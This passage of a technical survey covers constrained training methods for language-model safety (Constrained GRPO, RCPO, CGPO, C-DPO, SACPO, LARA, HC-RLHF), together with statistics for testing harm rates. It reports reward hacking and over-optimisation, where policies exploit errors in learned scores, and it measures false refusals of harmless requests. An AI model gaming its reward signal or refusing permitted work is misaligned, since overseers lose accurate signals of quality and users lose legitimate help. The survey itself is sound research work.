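Choosing prompts with mixed outcomes helps. Han sampled four answers to each of 598 harmful prompts, kept the 130 prompts that drew both harmful and harmless answers, and trained on 120 of them. However, the budget then applies to an unusual set of prompts, so it no longer indicates the rate of harm to expect on others. With budgets of 20%, 10% and 5%, the rates of harm on held-out prompts were 12.0%, 7.6% and 6.5%.

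The multiplier also depends on the scorer's average being right, which normalisation cannot ensure. If the scorer overstates the violation rate by $b$, an active constraint settles at a true rate of $d-b$. Han also set a 10% budget for refusing harmless requests, and the scorer overstated refusals by 16 points. Meeting the budget therefore required a true refusal rate of −6%, which is impossible. The refusal multiplier climbed to between 1.5 and 3.0, even though the model refused only about 2% of harmless requests.

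This pressure against refusing weakened the limit on harm. Harm was 7.6% with combined advantages and the uncorrected scorer. It fell to 4.8% after Han used labelled answers to convert the scores into accurate rates, with about 200 labels for each of the scorer's questions. Han corrected only the costs, so the reward kept the fine differences between raw scores. Refusals of harmless requests rose from 1.3% under ordinary GRPO to 4.0% on a held-out set of 100, still well within the budget.

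### SafeDojo's robot arm

A robot has few chances to learn from collisions, so *SafeDojo* (2026) trains a robot arm's policy inside a world model, a network that predicts the video the robot would see after each action. For each task, the policy proposes 16 sequences of movements. One network scores the predicted frames for progress, and another estimates the probability of hitting an obstacle at each step. The cost of a sequence is the average of its 16 highest collision probabilities, and the budget is 0.2.

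The policy update normalises reward and cost separately, as in Constrained GRPO, but uses an ordinary multiplier instead of softmax weights:

$$A=\hat R-\mu\hat C,\qquad \mu\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \mu+0.05\,(\bar C-0.2)\big).$$

The main measure was safe success, the share of attempts that finished the task without touching an obstacle. Training used only Level I scenes, where obstacles are near the target object. In Level II scenes, the obstacles are further away, in the arm's path. SafeVLA is an earlier constrained method without a world model, and WMPO uses a world model without a safety constraint.

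| Method | Level I task success | Level I safe success | Level II safe success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised training only | 52.1% | 39.0% | 43.4% |
| WMPO | 60.6% | 44.9% | 46.1% |
| SafeVLA | 54.3% | 45.0% | 49.5% |
| SafeDojo | 64.5% | 53.3% | 49.6% |

The improvement is substantial on familiar scenes but negligible on new ones. Even in Level I, about one in six successful attempts involved a collision. In a modest number of trials on a real arm, the policy completed 76% of attempts at five tasks, and 70% without a collision.

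Adapting the multiplier $\mu$ contributed little to these results. In a test on one task, fixing $\mu$ at 0.3 gave 46% safe success, and letting it adapt from 0.3 gave 48%. The starting value mattered far more, with safe success of 38% from 0.1, 58% from 0.2 and 26% from 0.6. Training lasted only 20 to 100 policy updates, and a cost 0.1 above budget moves $\mu$ by 0.005 per update, so 20 updates would change it by 0.1.

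At the chosen checkpoint the average predicted cost was 0.101, about half the budget, so the constraint was slack and the multiplier would have kept falling towards zero with more updates. *SafeDojo* adds that meeting a limit on predicted contacts does not show that the real robot meets the original limit. The predictions come from a world model whose errors accumulate over a sequence, and its collision labels don't distinguish a light touch from a hard impact.

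## Other ways to avoid a critic for each constraint

Constrained GRPO replaces cost critics with groups of sampled answers. Sampling these groups takes a lot of computing time and is impossible when a task allows only one attempt. Other methods train a single critic for all the signals, or let judges reject finished answers. A policy can also learn from stored pairs of answers without reinforcement learning, or its weights can stay fixed while a program enforces the limit on its output. Several of these methods save memory by dropping the constraint budget.

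### One critic for the penalised reward

Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), in *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization*, trained one critic directly on $r-\mu c$. Their method, RCPO, relies on the fact that expected values add up:

$$V_\mu(s)=V_r(s)-\mu V_c(s).$$

The critic doesn't learn the reward and cost values separately, so its predictions go out of date whenever $\mu$ changes. Suppose the policy can expect a reward of 50 and a cost of 30 from some state. With $\mu=0.5$, the correct prediction is $50 - 0.5 \times 30 = 35$. If $\mu$ rises to 0.6, the correct prediction falls to 32, and a critic that still predicts 35 is 3 too high. In general, the error is the change in $\mu$ times the expected cost.

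Like other critic errors, this lag adds only noise at $\lambda=1$ but biases the policy update at lower values. If a step raises the expected cost from 30 to 40, a critic that has not caught up still weights those 10 units by the old multiplier. At $\lambda=0$ the step's advantage is then 1 point too high, so the policy gets too small a penalty for moving into danger just after the multiplier has risen. RCPO limits the error by updating the critic fastest, the policy more slowly and $\mu$ slowest of all.

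The method can also handle constraints that are not sums of costs, such as a limit on a robot's average torque. The critic learns from a discounted penalty, while the multiplier update uses the actual constraint, measured on complete runs. Tessler and colleagues prove that the method converges to a feasible policy if every policy that locally minimises the discounted penalty also meets the constraint.

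Reward Constrained Policy Optimization tests its method, RCPO, on six simulated robots with a torque limit of 25%. Final torque use under RCPO ranged from 15.2% to 26.7% and was slightly above the limit on three robots. Fixed penalties did not transfer between robots. A weight of 0.1 left the humanoid at 28.5% torque, but held the half-cheetah to 13.9% with a reward of about zero. RCPO earned 1,547 on the half-cheetah. RCPO's worst result was on the two-legged walker, which met the limit even without a penalty, using 24.6% torque and earning 3,364. With RCPO it used 25.2% and earned 592.

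*Clipped-Objective Policy Gradients for Pessimistic Policy Optimization* (2023) tested RCPO with three policy-update rules on Safety Gym tasks. In these tests, the paper's own rule earned more reward than PPO or the older TRPO and reached the cost target about as fast.

### One network with several outputs

A single network can instead output $V_r$ and $V_c$ separately, and the program can combine them using the current $\mu$, so a change in the multiplier causes no error. For a 7-billion-parameter model with three constraints, one shared critic takes 112 GB instead of the 448 GB for four separate ones, because each extra output adds only a few thousand weights.

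The outputs can be combined correctly, as the equation shows, but one network may not learn them all well. Suppose half the answers earn a reward of 1 and 1% are harmful. Before the critic can tell prompts apart, its squared error is 0.25 for the reward and 0.0099 for the cost. The reward error then makes up 96% of the loss, so the shared layers mostly learn features that predict reward. Dividing each squared error by the variance of its signal balances the two, although the critic still has only a few harmful answers to learn from.

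### Adding the remaining budget to the state

Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, removed the cost critic by changing the environment. As in the almost-sure limits described earlier, the state includes the remaining budget, $z$. The budget starts at $z_0=d$ and falls with every cost:

$$z_{t+1}=\frac{z_t-c_t}{\gamma}.$$

Dividing by $\gamma$ accounts for discounting, since later costs use up less of a discounted budget. The agent earns its normal reward while the remaining budget $z_t$ is at least 0, and gets $-n$ at every step once it is negative. The result is an ordinary MDP with one reward and one critic, so any reinforcement-learning algorithm can train on it, with no multiplier to tune.

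The limit now applies to every run instead of the average. Sootla and colleagues prove that as $n$ grows, the optimal values approach those of a problem with an infinite penalty for exceeding the limit. With any finite $n$, however, enough extra reward can still outweigh the penalty. For example, a shortcut on the second-last step might earn 2 extra points but have a 0.1% chance of exceeding the limit. With $n=1{,}000$, the average penalty is about 1 point, so the best policy takes the shortcut.

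Because the budget is part of the state, training with random starting values of $z$ can teach a single policy to handle several budgets. Sootla and colleagues contrast adding the budget to the state with the earlier approach of adding the multiplier, which gives the policy a less direct measure of how close it is to a violation. *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation* (2026) extends the idea to tasks without an end.

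This method does little for a chatbot if the cost arrives after the last token, because the remaining budget doesn't change during generation. It makes more sense for an agent whose costs accumulate, such as one that spends money on tools.

### Judges that reject whole answers

In *The Perfect Blend*, Xu, Helenowski and colleagues at Meta (2024) introduced Constrained Generative Policy Optimization (CGPO), which replaces cost predictions with pass or fail verdicts from judges. They wanted to prevent reward hacking in a model learning several tasks at once. A reward model can give a high score to a wrong solution or a needless refusal, and a judge can catch such cases.

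Some judges were simple programs that compared mathematical results with the known answer, ran unit tests on code, and checked more than 30 kinds of instruction, such as a required number of paragraphs. Others were language models that checked for false claims, unsafe content and refusals of harmless requests. The team divided the prompts into five tasks: general chat, instruction following, maths and coding, user engagement, and harmful requests. Each task had its own judges and training settings, and one of three reward models. For every batch, the training program sampled answers, failed any that at least one judge rejected, and then updated the policy with one of three optimisers.

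CRPG is a policy-gradient method. It first compares the answer's score with that of a stored baseline answer $\bar y$ to the same prompt, because raw scores for different prompts are not comparable. The reward is

$$\mathbf 1[\text{pass}]\;\sigma\big(r(x,y)-r(x,\bar y)\big)\;\max\!\left(1-\frac{\log\pi(y\mid x)-\log\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}{k_{\max}},\,0\right),$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $k_{\max}$ limits the distance from the reference policy. A failed answer earns zero, however helpful it is. CRPG then subtracts the batch average.

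CRRAFT keeps only the passing answer with the highest reward and trains the policy to imitate it. CODPO pairs that answer with the failed answer with the lowest reward and applies direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a policy to favour one answer of a pair over the other.

Xu and colleagues started from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.0 model. After supervised training and a short warm-up with DPO, they ran each optimiser for 600 updates, each on 1,024 answers. AlpacaEval-2 measures how often a judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. HumanEval tests coding, and they ran it with either zero or four worked examples in the prompt.

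| Method | AlpacaEval-2 | MATH | HumanEval, no examples | HumanEval, four examples | Unsafe answers | False refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO warm-up | 13.3% | 44% | 15% | 70% | 3% | 16% |
| DPO | 16.3% | 45% | 59% | 70% | 2% | 17% |
| PPO | 24.8% | 46% | 0.6% | 66% | 3% | 12% |
| CGPO with CRPG | 25.9% | 48% | 76% | 71% | 5% | 4% |
| CGPO with CRRAFT | 43.2% | 47% | 70% | 68% | 2% | 12% |
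| CGPO with CODPO | 18.1% | 46% | 57% | 67% | 1% | 24% |

The most striking result is the collapse of PPO's zero-example score on coding. Its score with four examples hardly fell, which suggests that the model could still program but no longer presented its code in a form the test accepted. Without the judges, CRPG's zero-example scores also dropped after about 180 updates, so the judges seem to have prevented the collapse. PPO had no judges and used a single merged reward model, so comparing it with CRPG is less informative about the optimisers.

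The safety results are weaker. CGPO's formal objective requires every answer to pass, yet CRPG produced the most unsafe answers in the table, though it also refused the fewest harmless requests. CODPO produced the fewest unsafe answers but refused the most harmless requests. Without a budget for either error, the developers could not directly set the balance between them.

The convergence theorem for CRPG assumes that the best policy for its reward always passes. This is reasonable if the policy can choose the best answer to each prompt independently, since any passing answer earns more than a failed one. But a neural network has to generalise across prompts, and the reward can favour a policy that sometimes fails but gives better answers when it passes. For example, a policy that passes 95% of the time with an average reward of 0.8 on those answers scores 0.76 overall, which beats one that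 always passes and averages 0.7.

Judges also don't indicate how to improve when every answer in a group fails. If a model passes on 5% of attempts at a hard prompt, all four answers in a group fail 81% of the time. When that happens, CRRAFT imitates the stored baseline answer if it passes, and otherwise skips the prompt. CGPO has no multipliers, but it adds the gradients of the five tasks using fixed weights, so someone still has to decide how much weight to give chat relative to maths.

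Parts of the design reappeared in later work. *Boosting LLM Reasoning via Spontaneous Self-Correction* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2025), a Meta paper with several of the same authors, trained models to check their own solutions. It used RAFT, the method CRRAFT builds on, and a program to mark the results, but no constraint. The GDPO experiments that gave a length reward only to correct answers also used this kind of pass-or-fail condition.

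### A closed form for the constrained optimum

The exact optimum for a KL-penalised reward, given in the first section, also covers a constraint once $r-\mu c$ replaces $r$. For one prompt, define

$$Z_\mu(x)=\sum_y\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\mu c(x,y))/\beta},\qquad \pi_\mu(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{(r(x,y)-\mu c(x,y))/\beta}}{Z_\mu(x)}.$$

Taking the logarithm of the second formula gives $r-\mu c=\beta\log(\pi_\mu/\pi_{\text{ref}})+\beta\log Z_\mu$. Substituting this into the penalised objective gives, for any policy $\pi$,

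$$\mathbb{E}_\pi[r-\mu c]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})=\beta\log Z_\mu(x)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\mu).$$

Only the last term depends on $\pi$, and it is zero when $\pi=\pi_\mu$ and negative otherwise. The optimum is therefore $\pi_\mu$, and it is unique. Averaging over prompts and adding $\mu d$ gives the dual function

$$D(\mu)=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x[\log Z_\mu(x)]+\mu d.$$

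Its slope is still the budget minus the cost of the best policy. Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, also derive its curvature:

$$D''(\mu)=\frac1\beta\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\operatorname{Var}_{\pi_\mu}(c)\big]\ge 0.$$

The curvature is never negative, so raising $\mu$ never raises the cost. We now only have to search for one number instead of a whole policy. With several constraints, there is one variable for each, and the problem stays convex.

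Suppose a prompt has two equally likely answers. The first has a reward of 2 and a cost of 1, and the second has zero for both. With $\beta=1$, the probability of the first answer becomes $e^{2-\mu}/(1+e^{2-\mu})$, which is 88% without a penalty ($\mu=0$). This probability is also the expected cost, so a budget of 0.3 requires $2-\mu=\log(0.3/0.7)=-0.85$, or $\mu$ of about 2.85. A program can find this value by repeatedly halving an interval. The cost is 0.12 at $\mu=4$, 0.5 at 2, 0.27 at 3 and 0.38 at 2.5, so the required $\mu$ is between 2.5 and 3.

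The KL term makes this 30% mixture the only optimum at $\mu=2.85$. Without the KL term, the correct multiplier would be 2 and every mixture would be equally good, as in the fast and slow example.

A language model has too many possible answers to sum over in $Z_\mu$, so the program estimates the sum from samples of the reference policy. The estimate is poor when $\beta$ is small, because a few samples get nearly all the weight. A sample whose penalised score is 2 points higher counts 7 times as much at $\beta=1$ and nearly 500 million times as much at $\beta=0.1$.

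### From the formula to training on pairs

DPO uses the closed form in reverse. With $\mu=0$, the formula expresses the reward as $\beta\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Under the usual model of preferences, the chance that a person prefers one answer to another is the logistic function of their difference in reward, so that term cancels. The policy can therefore learn directly from pairs of a preferred answer $y^+$ and a rejected one $y^-$ by minimising

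$$-\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^+\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y^-\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^-\mid x)}\right).$$

Training requires no critic and no sampling. Only the policy and the frozen reference need to be in memory, which takes about 126 GB for a 7-billion-parameter model by the earlier estimate, compared with 378 GB for PPO-Lagrangian.

Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024), in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization*, added the multiplier. Their method, C-DPO, scores every stored answer with a reward model and a cost model, and draws new preference labels based on $r-\mu c$. It trains a policy on those labels, measures the policy's cost and adjusts $\mu$. In the two-answer example with $\mu=2.85$, the costly answer wins 30% of the new comparisons, and DPO then learns to give it 30% of the time. However, every new value of $\mu$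 requires another training run.

The C-DPO experiments used Llama-2-7B with a limit of 0 on the average cost. Beaver-v1 is the model from the first round of Safe RLHF. The cost model treats an answer with a positive cost as harmful. The last column gives the estimated share of such answers, assuming costs follow a bell curve with the reported spread.

| Model | Average reward | Average cost and spread | Estimated share above 0 |
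|---|---|---|---|
| DPO for helpfulness | 6.16 | 12.45 ± 18.63 | 75% |
| Beaver-v1 | 0.39 | −11.64 ± 10.14 | 13% |
| C-DPO, μ = 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 ± 12.41 | 22% |
| C-DPO, μ = 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 ± 16.70 | 49% |

Liu and colleagues call the last model optimal because it earns the highest reward within the limit. It meets their constraint, but by this estimate about half its answers are harmful. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) credits C-DPO with explicit safety guarantees, but those guarantees cover only the average cost. Beaver-v1 started from a different base model, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

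*One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) avoids the repeated runs by first minimising the dual function to find $\mu$, then training once on preferences that use that value. In the example above, C-DPO would need four training runs to try four values of $\mu$, while this method would need one. Finding the correct multiplier still depends on the reward and safety models being right, and the paper leaves imperfect models and experiments with several constraints to later work.

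### Aligning for one goal at a time

*Stepwise Alignment for Constrained Language Model Policy Optimization* (SACPO; Wachi, Tran and colleagues, 2024) splits training into a helpfulness stage and a safety stage. This works because $e^{(r-\mu c)/\beta}=e^{r/\beta}\,e^{-\mu c/\beta}$. A developer can first train for helpfulness with a KL weight of $\beta$, then train the result for safety with a KL weight of $\beta/\mu$, using the helpful model as the new reference. In the two-answer example, the first stage raises the probability of the costly answer from 50% to 88%, and the second lowers it to 30%, the same as joint training would give.

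The two stages can use different prompts and different kinds of labels. For example, one can learn from pairs of answers while the other uses KTO, a method that learns from single answers marked good or bad. A developer can also start from a published model that is already helpful and run only the safety stage.

SACPO does not find $\mu$, so Wachi and colleagues suggest a shortcut. They train the safety stage once with a multiplier $\bar\mu$ that is deliberately too large, then average the weights of the resulting model with those of the helpful model. If they could average the log-probabilities of whole answers instead, giving the safer model a share $q$, the result would be exactly the optimum for a multiplier of $q\bar\mu$. With $\bar\mu=5$ and a share of 57%, that multiplier would be 2.85. Averaging network weights only approximates this, so each mixture still has to be tested.

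The experiments used Alpaca-7B and the same kind of preference data as Safe RLHF. GPT-4 compared the trained models' answers with those of Alpaca-7B before this training, using 129 ordinary prompts for helpfulness and 83 adversarial ones for safety. Helpfulness and safety had separate prompts because, in early tests, GPT-4 rated safe answers to dangerous prompts as more helpful than people did. Several SACPO models beat Safe RLHF on both measures. With only 83 safety prompts, the standard error of a win rate can be as large as 5.5 percentage points, so small differences in safety are weak evidence.

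The order of the stages usually made little difference, but it did matter in one setting with a very strong second stage. In theory, the stages are interchangeable because each one reaches its exact optimum, which doesn't happen in real training. Using KTO instead of DPO for the safety stage worked much worse, and the researchers could not explain why.

### Safety labels and relative limits

SafeDPO needs neither a cost model nor a multiplier. *Suan* (2026), which revisits the method, explains that each answer in the data is labelled safe or unsafe. If the preferred answer is unsafe and the other is safe, SafeDPO swaps them, so the safe answer becomes the preferred one. The loss also requires a larger margin between the two answers when only one is safe. *BSO* (2026) points out that this extra margin is a heuristic and does not follow from the constrained objective. SafeDPO is the simplest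 of these methods to run, but users cannot set a target rate of harm, such as 1% instead of 5%.

*Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025), or MOPO, keeps a limit but expresses it through preferences. The policy maximises the probability that its answers beat those of a comparison policy on the main objective, while meeting a minimum that the developer sets for each other objective. The 2026 conference version reports stable training and higher rewards than rival methods on models with billions of parameters. A chapter of *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) claims only that MOPO matches or surpasses the baselines, and leaves a rigorous theory to future work.

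Using preferences avoids having to decide where zero lies on a cost scale, but the limit is then relative, so an answer can be less harmful than the comparison policy's answer and still be harmful.

In *Offline Constrained RLHF with Multiple Preference Oracles*, Latham and Moharrami (2026) maximise the expected reward of one group of people while keeping that of a protected group above a minimum. Their method fits one reward function to each group's preference comparisons and solves the convex dual, with one multiplier per constraint. It also works when the comparisons come from two criteria, such as safety and helpfulness, instead of two groups.

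With a single constraint and $T$ gradient steps, the shortfall is at most the error in the protected group's estimated reward plus a term proportional to $1/(T+1)$. A more cautious version raises the required minimum by that estimated error, and its policy then meets the true constraint with high probability. If the data cannot support a feasible policy, the program stops without returning one, which few methods for language models do.

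The conditions are strict, because each reward must be a weighted sum of known features and the program must compute averages over all prompts and answers exactly. The minimum also needs a fixed zero point, as the cost limit in Safe RLHF did. The main error bound grows with $e^{2B}$, where $B$ limits the size of the reward weights. The largest fitted value in the experiment was about 116, which makes that factor roughly $10^{101}$, so the bound is too loose to be useful there.

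In the experiment, the policy chose between two stored answers to each prompt, and no language model was trained. The policy was trained to maximise a safety score while achieving 70% of the available gain in helpfulness. It met this target to within 0.001 in training and slightly exceeded it on test data, but both results were measured with the same fitted reward functions that it had optimised. The step sizes and final averaging also differed from those in the theorems.

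Another weakness of all the methods that learn from stored answers is that they never train on what the new policy writes, so the model can fit the recorded pairs without becoming safe on new prompts. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Safety Alignment via Balanced Direct Preference Optimization*, report severe overfitting of this kind. They trace it to the model learning one answer of a pair better than the other, and adjust the strength of training on each to compensate.

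### Enforcing the limit while generating

The closed form can also guide a model whose weights never change. Chittepu and colleagues call their version LARA. It has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to each of a small set of calibration prompts from the frozen model.
2. Score the answers with the reward and cost models, and find the $\mu$ that minimises the estimated dual.
3. When a user sends a prompt, use $r-\mu c$ to guide the model's answer.

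If the safety budget changes, the developer repeats the second step with the saved scores, which takes far less computation than retraining.

When the program chooses among whole answers with probability proportional to $e^{(r-\mu c)/\beta}$, the multiplier $\mu$ has an exact meaning, and the choice approaches the constrained optimum as the number of candidates grows. Chittepu and colleagues mostly use best-of-$N$ selection, a different policy that takes the highest-scoring candidate. In the two-answer example with $\mu=2.85$, the harmless answer always scores higher, so best-of-four gives the costly one only when all four candidates are costly, which happens 6% of the time, well below the 30% that the budget allows.

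Choosing token by token is harder, because the exact rule requires the average of $e^{(r-\mu c)/\beta}$ over every possible continuation. Existing methods replace this average with a critic's score for the unfinished text, which is inexact even if the critic predicts the mean penalised score perfectly. For example, if half the continuations have a penalised score of 2 and half have 0, the critic predicts 1, but at $\beta=1$ the correct guiding score is $\log\frac{e^2+1}{2}=1.43$. The LARA paper therefore describes its method as a heuristic in this setting.

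LARA was tested on two models with 3 billion parameters. With best-of-$N$, values of $\mu$ below the calibrated one broke the cost limit, and values above it met the limit but gave less helpful answers. The same pattern held for a model with 8 billion parameters. On 1,024 test prompts, LARA with best-of-$N$ gave the best balance of helpfulness and harmlessness of any method that doesn't change the model's weights, though Safe RLHF did best overall. For Llama, LARA with best-of-$N$ was more helpful than SafeDPO and about as harmless, according to separate reward and cost models.

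CD-Q, which trains a value function for unfinished text, was the strongest of the three token-level methods. The other two used reward models to score partial answers, and their output was less helpful than the original model's. A critic therefore remains useful even when the policy is fixed.

The results were different with GPT-4o-mini as judge, since its ratings for best-of-$N$ barely changed with $\mu$. Its helpfulness and harmlessness ratings had a correlation of 0.73, against 0.13 for the scoring models, and Chittepu and colleagues conclude that it merges the two qualities. That is plausible, but some of the improvement may also appear only in the cost models' scores. A test with human judges could settle the question.

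The theory is little help in choosing the number of calibration samples. With rewards and costs between −1 and 1, $\beta=1$ and a search range from 0 to 2, the guarantee requires more than 6 billion answers per prompt, though the experiments show that far fewer can work. A more practical risk is that users send more dangerous prompts than the calibration set contained. The paper suggests recalibrating on random resamples of the prompts and choosing one of the higher multipliers, but this can't account for kinds of prompt that the set lacks.

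Generating several candidates also multiplies the computation needed for every request, whereas training happens only once. Anyone who obtains the model's weights can skip the selection step.

The table compares these approaches.

| Approach | What it needs | What it can promise |
|---|---|---|
| Critic of the penalised reward (RCPO) | One critic that keeps up with $\mu$, and measured costs | The average within budget after convergence, under the theorem's conditions |
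| Shared critic with one output per signal | One critic and enough examples of every cost | The same kind of limit as the multiplier method that uses it |
| Remaining budget in the state (Sauté RL) | One critic, costs that arrive during the run, and a large penalty | Every run within budget as the penalty grows without limit |
| Judges (CGPO) | Reliable pass or fail checks and some passing answers | No set rate of violations |
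| C-DPO and one-shot dualisation | Stored answers, a KL penalty, and reward and cost estimates | The average within budget if the estimates and training are accurate |
| Stepwise alignment (SACPO) | Separate data for each goal and a value for $\mu$ | The constrained optimum if $\mu$ is right and both stages train perfectly |
| SafeDPO | Preference pairs with safety labels | A preference for safe answers, with no budget |
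| MOPO | Preference pairs for each objective and a comparison policy | A minimum relative to the comparison policy, without a full theory |
| Several preference sources, offline | Comparisons from each source, suitable features and exact averages | The average above a minimum with high probability, or no policy at all |
| Choosing among whole answers (LARA) | Reward and cost models, calibration prompts and several candidates per request | The average within budget for proportional sampling with many candidates |
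| Guiding each token (LARA) | Scores for unfinished text | A calibrated trade-off, with no guarantee on the budget |

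## Checking whether the trained policy meets its constraints

A policy that stays within its cost limit during training may still exceed it in use. Training estimates the cost from small batches while the policy is changing, and the policy adapts to the training prompts and the cost model. A proper check uses a fixed policy, new prompts and enough answers to detect violations at the permitted rate. It must also test whether a low measured cost means little actual harm.

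### How many clean tests a limit needs

Suppose a policy gives harmful answers at rate $p$. The chance that $n$ independent tests all come back clean is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on the rate is the value of $p$ at which this chance falls to 5%:

$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac3n.$$

After 300 tests without a violation, the 95% upper confidence bound on the policy's violation rate is about 1%, and after 3,000 it is about 0.1%. A single violation in $n$ tests raises the bound to about $4.7/n$, so getting the bound down to 1% then takes about 470 tests.

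Public test sets are too small for the stricter limit. According to *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026), a model with a true harm rate of 0.1% would pass all 313 prompts in the StrongREJECT set 73% of the time. The largest set in that review has 2,100 prompts, and a clean result on it supports a limit of 0.14%.

The bound holds for one planned test of one policy. If a team tests 20 checkpoints on 300 prompts each, and every checkpoint has a true violation rate of 1%, there is a 63% chance that at least one shows no violations. That checkpoint needs a fresh test before anyone quotes a bound for it.

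Drug researchers use the same rule for side effects that nobody in a trial had. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical reviewers, advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for them. For a chatbot, the equivalent is the share of harmful answers that the judge detects. If that share is 80%, then 300 answers without an alarm support an upper limit of 1.25% on the rate of harmful answers, instead of 1%.

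### Several answers to the same prompt

To estimate the average rate of constraint violations, it is better to sample one answer to each of 300 prompts than a hundred answers to each of three, because three prompts reveal little about the others. However, if the policy violates a constraint only occasionally on a given prompt, a single answer will usually miss it.

*Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) measured how many prompts show no failure in a few attempts but fail when tried many more times. Two models answered 5,694 prompts five times each, then 150 times each in a separate run. For one model, 4,923 prompts had no failure in the five attempts, and 790 of these had at least one in the 150. For the other model, the figure was 214 of 5,610. These prompts matter when users can retry. If each attempt has a 1% chance of a harmful answer, 100 attempts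 have a 63% chance of producing at least one.

In *Evaluating Reliability Gaps in Large Language Model Safety via Repeated Prompt Sampling* (2026), about 5.5% of answers failed even at temperature zero, where a model should always pick its most probable token. *The Instability of Safety* (2025) recommends sampling at least three answers per prompt, because the verdict from one answer matched the majority verdict from 20 for only 92.5% of prompts, while three answers raised agreement to 95%. However, a majority verdict counts a prompt as safe even when nine of its 20 answers are harmful, so it is the wrong measure for rare failures.

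### Building the test into training

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, added a final test to the design of Safe RLHF. Their method, HC-RLHF, has four steps:

1. Set aside some of the prompts.
2. Train on the rest, with a stricter limit on the average cost.
3. Have the finished policy answer the held-out prompts, and compute an upper bound on its average cost.
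4. Return the policy if the bound is within budget, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

With $m$ held-out answers whose costs have mean $\bar C$ and standard deviation $s$, the bound is

$$\bar C+t_{1-\delta,\,m-1}\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}.$$

Here $\delta$ is the accepted chance of returning a policy that is over budget, and $t$ is a quantile of Student's t distribution, about 1.28 when $\delta=0.1$ and $m$ is large. Suppose the average cost is −0.5, the standard deviation is 10 and the budget is 0. With 4,000 answers, the bound is −0.3, so the policy passes, but with only 100 answers the bound is 0.8, so the program returns no policy.

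The stricter limit in step 2 makes a pass more likely. It also allows for the risk that a policy may look safe by luck, because training compares many policies on the same data. The extra margin is $s\,(4t/\sqrt B+2t/\sqrt m)$, where $B$ is the batch size. In the example with 4,000 held-out answers and a batch of 64, training has to bring the average cost about 6.9 below the budget, and nearly all of that margin comes from the small batch.

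The probability that the program returns an over-budget policy is guaranteed to be at most $\delta$, assuming the average held-out cost is normally distributed. This assumption is reasonable for large samples of graded costs but not for rare violations. If the cost is a 0-or-1 indicator and all 300 tests are clean, the standard deviation is zero, so the formula gives a bound of zero when the correct bound is 1%. Chittepu and colleagues offer Hoeffding's inequality as an alternative, which assumes only that costs are bounded. It is much looser and would need about 15,000 clean answers to support a 1% limit at 95% confidence.

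The budget is also hard to interpret. HC-RLHF trained its cost model only on comparisons, without the extra terms that Safe RLHF uses to set the zero point, so a budget of 0 has no fixed meaning.

In 30 trials with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and $\delta=0.1$, HC-RLHF never returned an unsafe policy. By the rule above, this puts the failure rate below 9.5%, just inside the 10% target. But every candidate passed the final test, so the trials don't show whether the test would catch an unsafe one. A second experiment ran a 3-billion-parameter model once at each of five budgets from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest, −9 and −12. GPT-4 also compared the two methods' answers to 100 prompts. HC-RLHF won 46% of the comparisons on harmlessness and lost 29%, and on helpfulness it won 55% and lost 30%. Safe RLHF trained without the extra margin, so a stricter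 budget might have narrowed the safety gap.

### When the mix of prompts changes

A policy can have a low average rate of harmful answers even if it often answers one group of prompts harmfully. Suppose 2% of a chatbot's prompts ask about medication doses. If 40% of its answers to these prompts are harmful, and 0.1% of its other answers are, the overall rate is 0.9%, within a 1% limit. A random test of 300 prompts would contain only about six on medication. If a pharmacy then adopts the chatbot and the share of such prompts rises to 10%, the overall rate becomes 4.1%, although the policy has not changed.

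HC-RLHF's guarantee doesn't cover this case, because it assumes that prompts during use come from the same distribution as the training prompts. Chittepu and colleagues point out that users may also rephrase harmful requests to avoid detection.

A separate limit for each group is more robust, because if every group has a harm rate below 1%, so does every mixture of them. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a guide to drug safety, describes the same practice for patients, applying the $3/n$ rule to each age or gender group. Separate limits require many more tests. For the 14 harm categories in Safe RLHF, 300 clean tests each would come to 4,200. Having 95% confidence in all 14 bounds at once would take about 560 per category. Even then, the result wouldn't cover prompts that belong to none of the groups.

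### When a learned score stops tracking quality

The most serious objection to constrained training is that it limits a measured cost rather than harm itself. Any learned score has errors, and a policy trained on it can learn to exploit them. The score then keeps improving while the quality it should measure gets worse, which is called over-optimisation.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this with a synthetic set-up, because it would have taken too many human ratings otherwise. A "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters played the role of people. It labelled pairs of answers, and smaller proxy models learned from its labels. The researchers then optimised against a proxy and tracked the gold score, which first rose and then fell. With $u$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score was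 close to

$$u\,(a-b\,u)\ \text{ for best-of-}n\text{ selection},\qquad u\,(a-b\log u)\ \text{ for PPO},$$

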